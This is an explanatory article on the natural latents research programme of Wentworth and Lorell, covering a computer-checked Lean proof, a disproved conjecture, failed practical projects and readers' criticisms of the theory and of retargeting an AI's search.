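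They nearly had a proof for two fair bits, and hoped to extend it by showing that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the error of the best copy or constant. A reader showed that this can't work in general. Let X1 and X2 be long strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but a constant would miss all of it and a copy would include an entire unshared half. A general proof therefore needs a way to split up the information correctly in each case. Harwood and Gillen had no promising approach, and suggested in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

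### The computer-checked proof

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Lorell had spent about a month trying ways to get language models to write the proof.

The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. For some function Λ′ of the observables, and for any latent Λ whatever:

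I(X1;X2|Λ′) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

The constant C is the same for every distribution, and the first proof gave 1771. So the conjecture is true, but with a much larger factor than the 9 in the failed proof. The old bound also applied to each error separately, while the new one compares totals, so three stochastic errors of ε each allow a total deterministic error of up to 3 × 1771 × ε.

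The main danger with a Lean proof is that the computer may check a correct proof of the wrong statement. A reader had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to that version. The reader also ran the proof through a stricter checking tool. This is far better evidence than either of the 2025 posts had. Someone else spent about three weeks on the problem with Anthropic's model Fable, but gave up after the model had found and repaired flaws in its own argument dozens of times.

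Contributors used AI models to bring the constant down to 698 and then to 96. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.838, but a contributor has since shown that it is at least 1.948. Lorell expects it to be about 2 to 5.

The contributor who raised the lower bound also proved a version for any number of observables, mainly with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The bound in this version depends on the number of observables. It covers latents that can be recovered from any single observable, and weaker ones that need all the observables but one.

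A stronger version, which keeps the mediation error no larger than before and lets only the redundancy errors grow, is false. For the bits that differ 11% of the time, a counterexample is a Λ that equals X1 with a probability of 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, slightly over the limit, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.5 bits, 100 times the stochastic latent's total. Lowering the 1% probability makes this ratio arbitrarily large. If the rule allows even a little extra mediation error, this counterexample no longer gives an unlimited ratio.

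### What the constant is worth

Suppose a stochastic natural latent has a very good total error of 0.001 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.77 bits. For a pair of bits, that bound adds no information, because even a constant latent has an error of at most one bit. With C = 96, the bound falls to 0.096 bits, which is useful.

Coins of unknown bias are harder. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias has two redundancy errors of about half a bit each, so its total error is about one bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. But the two batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so a constant latent already does far better than that. In a case like this, C would have to fall to about 4 before the guarantee improved on a constant latent.

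The other reason to look for a constructive proof is to understand the problem better. The failed proof at least explained where a deterministic latent would come from, whereas the new proof shows that a good one exists but gives little insight into how to build it. Lorell did not write the new proof out in prose and described it as "not suitable for even impolite human company". When a reader asked why the problem had been so hard, Lorell had no idea. Lorell would like a constructive proof, and expects one with a nearly optimal constant to reveal more about the problem's structure.

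The contributor who extended the theorem to more observables called the question a fun challenge but didn't consider it particularly important for the wider research on natural abstractions. That seems fair for translation, since the translation theorem doesn't depend on the answer. The answer matters more to anyone who finds stochastic latents in data and wants to turn them into concepts that the theorem covers.

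### The bounty on maximal redunds

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered a second $500 for proof of a stronger conjecture, which would also have settled the first. The conjecture was that any two observables have a maximal redund, a latent that is approximately redundant and contains nearly all the information about them found in any other approximate redund. Its errors should be at most a small multiple of the error allowed in the others. When the errors are zero, the block label is again a solution. A general result would have made natural latents easier to compute, and they hoped to base a new version of the Telephone Theorem on it.

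This conjecture is false as stated. One reader sketched the reason using many independent pairs of noisy bits. A copy of one bit from any single pair is a redund with a small error. A maximal redund has to contain nearly all of these copies, so it picks up some error from every pair, and the total error grows without limit as pairs are added.

Another reader later wrote a full proof with a different example, in which X1 is a string of n random bits and X2 is the same string, except that with a small probability ε the whole string is erased. Each bit is a redund with an error of about ε. A latent that always keeps all n bits has an error of about nε. One that drops them after an erasure avoids this error, but it reveals whether an erasure happened, which can't be determined from X1. This adds an error of roughly ε log₂(1/ε). With 100 bits and ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, either latent has an error of about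 100ε, and with longer strings and rarer erasures the error can exceed any fixed multiple of ε.

The first reader suggested allowing a redund more error if it contains more shared information, which might make a weaker version hold. These examples do not affect Lorell's theorem, because it compares a deterministic latent with one stochastic latent at a time and counts the mediation error of both. It does not require one latent to absorb all the others.

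## Attempts at practical use and the change of agenda

Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply natural latents almost as soon as they had the definition. The theory could handle approximation, so at the end of 2023 they turned to what Wentworth calls the theory-practice gap. He wanted to eventually build a product, because its users would show where the theory failed and they could correct it. Two years later they had no working application to report, and their main effort had moved to questions that natural latents leave open.

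### The image editor

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, so it must somehow represent what each picture contains. Wentworth and Lorell planned to find the natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users edit those latents. Other people had built similar editors, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture.

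Wentworth expected that even a correct theory would normally need many rounds of trial and error before it worked in practice. He and Lorell tried to "speedrun" this process by choosing the easiest and crudest method at every step. They thought this might be enough, and that if it wasn't, they would at least get useful feedback. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well. Both came to regard the project as a major mistake, mainly because they had learned so little from it.

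The method probably contributed to this, because when the crudest version of an idea fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the idea or the shortcuts were at fault.

Wentworth had run smaller tests before. In the comments on the 2022 update of *The Plan*, he reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but that this "basically did not work". He had also calculated a local kind of abstraction in a small image generator trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which he said had worked "quite well".

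A reader later asked how the good result fitted with the failed editor. Wentworth answered that both attempts had succeeded to about the same degree, but that the standard was now much higher. With the digits, he had been content to move anything in any natural way, while for the editor he and Lorell wanted to be able to "move one person's head".

This answer is candid but not encouraging. A person's head is just the sort of human concept that natural latents are supposed to pick out, so the theory should have helped most with the gap between those two standards.

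### Fluids and a second image project

After working on the editor, the pair spent a few months on theory, including the extension to Solomonoff inductors, a simple theorem about coherent choice and a model of human values. They also spent several weeks of 2024 on fluid mechanics.

A fluid simulator can't follow every molecule, so people have to work out which summary quantities matter and write code for several levels of detail by hand. Wentworth hoped that natural latents would supply the summaries automatically. He thought that, ideally, a simulator built this way would make every existing one obsolete. It would also have been a good test of the theory, since anyone can measure a simulator's accuracy for a given amount of computing. By the end of the year the project had produced nothing notable.

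By then the pair had started another project with an image generator, but Wentworth gave no details. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he reports no outcome for either project. He does say that natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal little about the law itself. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to simulate a fluid, because knowing that temperature and pressure are the right summaries doesn't tell a programmer how they change over time.

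### Why images and not language

Most interpretability researchers study language models, which Wentworth calls a mistake. He mainly wants to know what kinds of patterns exist in the physical world, and isn't very interested in the insides of networks for their own sake. He thinks nobody can say much about how a network represents these patterns until they know what the patterns are. He considers text a poor place to start because words are already people's high-level descriptions of the world. A researcher who finds a statistical link between "human" and "dog" in a language model still has to work out what it implies about actual humans and dogs, which is hard. With an image generator, the researcher has to work up from pixels, and in doing so learns what visual patterns make up a dog.

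Several readers objected. One said that images are messy because each is a grid of pixels showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, whereas text comes with much of the useful processing already done. Wentworth replied that this processing is one of the main things he wants to understand.

Another reader thought that the choice matters little for the questions interpretability can currently address, such as why networks develop separate modules or how they correct errors in their own activations, because the answers should be much the same whatever the training data. Wentworth thought this showed what is wrong with the field, since researchers ask about things inside the network when they need to know how those things relate to the environment. The reader did accept that images suit Wentworth's own purpose. His argument seems a good reason for him to study images but a weaker one for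 everyone else to stop studying language models, particularly since those are the systems people are most worried about.

Others disagreed about whether large models are easier or harder to interpret than small ones. One suggested trying Wentworth and Lorell's ideas on absurdly oversized image models, but suspected they couldn't afford the computing power.

Wentworth is also reluctant to count other people's experiments in his favour. Blee-Goldman, in *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, asked whether the natural abstraction hypothesis gains support from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, a 2025 paper on converting one model's numerical representations of text into another's. Wentworth replied, in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, that such a paper is technically evidence but "probably irrelevant". By default, he assumes that researchers who publish empirical machine-learning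 papers aren't measuring what they think they are, and he applies this assumption even to a result that would help him. Since he had learned little from his own experiments, this leaves the theory with hardly any empirical support from neural networks.

### The 2024 update

Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth, published the 2024 update of The Plan on 31 December, five days after a post he called a postmortem of the whole alignment field. Much of his earlier optimism had come from a hope that the field would soon settle on shared foundations and then progress much faster. He had largely given up that hope, and put the chance of a good outcome definitely below 50%.

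He and Lorell would therefore have to do more of the work themselves. Earlier that year they had estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was possible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and a working feedback loop between theory and practice could provide a similar gain. The image editor, however, had failed to start that loop.

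Wentworth's forecasts depended on whether reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and o3 would soon be able to improve themselves without help. If they could, he expected that to happen within two to three years, and AI would then have to do much of the alignment research. His median guess was that they couldn't and that the excitement about them was overblown. In that case, he expected to have about ten years, and thought another AI winter, a slump in interest and investment, was likely within a year or so. No winter had come by late 2026. Because the forecast was conditional, this counts mostly against his guess that the excitement was overblown.

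Short timelines still don't change Wentworth's priorities much. He expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even if AI does the research, because somebody has to tell real progress from slop. Lorell's Lean proof of August 2026 avoided this problem because a computer could check what the language models had written. But most of the questions Wentworth now considers important are not yet precise enough to state in Lean.

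### The next foothold

By the end of 2025, the pair's main focus had shifted away from natural latents. Wentworth still calls them a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He thinks he and Lorell can get only a little further with them, and describes the search for the next foothold as "wide open, very exploratory". Lorell's Lean proof is part of the older work on natural latents.

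Wentworth sees two ways to look for it. The territory-first approach is to start from physical systems and work out what makes certain summaries of them uniquely useful. In a box of gas, for example, every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who is even slightly unsure of the starting state soon knows nothing about the gas beyond its total energy, number of molecules and volume. These quantities are the best available summary for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, and explaining why requires almost no reference to the observer's mind.

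Wentworth lists four things that this approach still has to explain:

- **Diagrams.** Nearly every technical diagram, from a circuit to a chart of dependencies, is what mathematicians call a string diagram, made of boxes joined by lines. Nobody has proved that this format suits all high-level descriptions, or found a more general one.
- **Representation.** It is still unclear which ways of encoding a natural latent's information are themselves natural.
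- **Laws.** There is no general method for getting from low-level detail to high-level rules such as the gas laws or the laws of circuits.
- **Sampling.** Given the high-level summary, it is still hard to generate a realistic small patch of low-level detail. The patch has to fit its surroundings, so one first needs a realistic boundary, and Wentworth doesn't know how to generate that either.

One reader suggested that diagrams of boxes and lines may be common because human minds can't track many interacting causes at once, in which case the format reflects human limits more than physics. For example, no textbook has a diagram that explains why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. People simulate the molecules instead. Another reader thought that a textbook could explain a coarser difference, such as why the figure is −98 and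 not −108.

The mind-first approach would start by training several kinds of network on images or video of the real world, then comparing what each represents and how, to find what they have in common. Ideally, researchers would discover how networks encode structure in the environment before knowing what that structure is. They could then examine a trained network to identify the natural abstractions in the world it learned from.

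Wentworth says he understands this side less. One tool he lists is singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. He thinks it gives the right mental picture of learning but doesn't answer the main question. A reader doubted that even the picture was right, because the standard theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible solution, while real training only explores solutions near its current one.

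The difference could be very large. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until every part is in place. Local training can find it only by chance, and the expected time grows exponentially with the number of parts. If training can instead assemble it from useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest chunk. What a network learns would then depend on which solutions it can reach in small steps, as well as on which patterns exist in the world. The reader hadn't worked this out in full or tested it, but a mind-first theory will need some account of it.

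### Praise for the mathematics

The work on natural latents did well in LessWrong's yearly review, in which users assess older posts. One reviewer wrote that *Natural Latents: The Math* deserves to be remembered as a classic because it tackles a hard and important set of problems and contains an actual technical result, which the reviewer felt was getting rarer on the site. Another had spent two or three days reconstructing the main proof from memory and expected to use the tools.

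The extension to Solomonoff inductors persuaded another reviewer that natural latents are a useful concept for the theory of agents, not just a by-product of one style of probability diagram. But the post included no rigorous example of such a latent. As an example, the reviewer suggested running a sufficiently complex program on several long random strings and treating the outputs as the observables. The program should then very probably be a natural latent.

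This praise is mostly for the mathematics. The reviewer who called the post a classic also noted that the authors seemed to have had difficulty building anything useful with it, and that it is an open question which environments contain many natural latents. The same reviewer raised a problem for interpretability: an AI with plenty of computing power might drop the concept "tree" and keep a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The theorems would still hold, because the catalogue would contain all the information in "tree", but a person looking for the concept might not find it. A less enthusiastic reviewer mainly used natural latents to judge whether a remark was at the right level of detail for a conversation, and hadn't got much value from them so far.

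### Theory, practice and the variety of concepts

In 2022 Wentworth had written that if theory advanced quickly while practice lagged, that could be a warning that the theory was losing touch with reality. At the time, the gap was too small to worry him. After the 2024 update, a reader reminded him of this and worried that more theorems wouldn't be much progress if the hard part was getting results in deep learning. Wentworth replied that the difficulty had been about what he expected. He worried instead that findings about today's networks would stop being relevant. If a future system in effect simulated a whole society of speakers, its words would relate to its effects on the world very differently than a simple chatbot's do.

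This explains why he doesn't rely on current networks alone, but it doesn't show that the theory works anywhere else. Another reader suggested looking for tests in artificial life and computational biology, including Michael Levin's work on how bodies take shape. Wentworth agreed that biology is one of the main fields where his tools should apply, but he thought artificial life and computational biology had little theory to connect with. He allowed that he might just not know of it.

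The harshest criticism came in comments on the 2025 update. A reader who had spent several months studying language and animal communication accused Wentworth of a mistake that Francis Bacon had found in the followers of Aristotle: leaping from a few examples to the most general principles. Natural latents, on this view, lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". The reader recommended studying individual words in detail and generalising slowly, and saw little sign of the progress that the 2024 estimate required. (The reader also admitted to not having followed the work closely since mid-2024.)

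Another critic went further and doubted that concepts have a formula at all. The critic compared asking for one to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on very many separate ideas. The critic guessed that about 10,000 people in history, or perhaps only 1,000, had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, but still ranked him very likely among the top ten for understanding alignment.

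A commenter on the 2023 version of *The Plan* had given a reason for the same doubt. The commenter argued that pressure is a precise concept because a few isolated factors determine it, but goals and abstractions may depend on billions of partly independent factors. If so, the search for equally precise concepts starts to look hopeless. The commenter still suspected, like Wentworth, that precise concepts exist and that researchers have been looking at the wrong units.

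Wentworth and Lorell can partly answer the objection that a single latent can't capture every kind of concept, because they regard natural latents as a foundation for building richer structures. But most of those structures are still missing, and the critics ask whether a few general principles will be enough to build them.

Even within the theory, there may be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, who studied the natural abstraction hypothesis in a fellowship with the research group Dovetail, points out that a collection of dogs has one natural latent for "dog" but that every smaller group also shares some information. Twenty dogs form over a million such groups. The uniqueness theorem applies once someone has chosen the observables, so it doesn't predict which of these latents an AI would learn.

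*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) accepts the theorems but disputes the inference from them to claims about the world. It argues that even in thermodynamics, someone has to choose which microscopic states to group, and that if AI models resemble each other, that may be because people trained them all on photographs, text and code from a world at human scale. *Abstractions are not Natural* also argues against the hypothesis. The gas example answers part of this criticism, since chaos erases the same details for every observer. But it only covers predictions made after many collisions, and an observer interested in the next few would need different variables.

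A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* thought both sides were partly wrong and cited results from a model that learns which things tend to occur together. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, so the model had picked up real temporal structure. The signal also carried over between text and gene-expression data. On one test, it raised a score from 0.534, barely better than chance, to 0.902 out of 1. The commenter argued that shared training data alone wouldn't produce this.

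### Human values and retargeting

Even if an AI shares most human concepts, it may lack the ones that matter most for The Plan. The reader who cited Bacon argued that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans because of how human minds are built, and would be less natural for an AI. Human values also change as people reflect, in ways that depend on how their minds are built. The AI would therefore need an indirect target, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It is unlikely to form that concept unless somebody teaches it.

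Another reader replied that a good outcome requires being able to point to a concept in an AI, and that building the AI more like a human makes it more likely to contain the concept but not more likely that anyone can point to it.

The AI safety researcher Davidad is much more optimistic. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, he suggests that leading language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. If that is right, the concept is less tied to human minds than the critics think. But a model's good behaviour doesn't show where in its network the concept is, and Wentworth's plan requires finding it.

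The plan's last step, retargeting the search, also drew criticism. The critic who compared concepts to economies argued that a mind's values are spread messily throughout it. If someone alone on an island had their brain edited to make them spend the next 50 years on one problem in number theory, they would sooner or later ask why they were doing this. Removing their ability to ask would also damage their ability to do mathematics, because research depends on constantly asking which questions are worth pursuing.

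A defender of retargeting pointed out that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans aren't much worse than the ones they make for themselves. The defender added that general problem-solvers constantly break problems into smaller ones, so whatever does the solving must keep accepting new targets. The critic agreed that retargeting works for short periods, perhaps ten minutes on a mathematical problem. After a few more hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more hopeful about long-term retargeting towards well-defined research problems, but still considered human values a much stranger target, since the edit would have to hold however far the AI developed.
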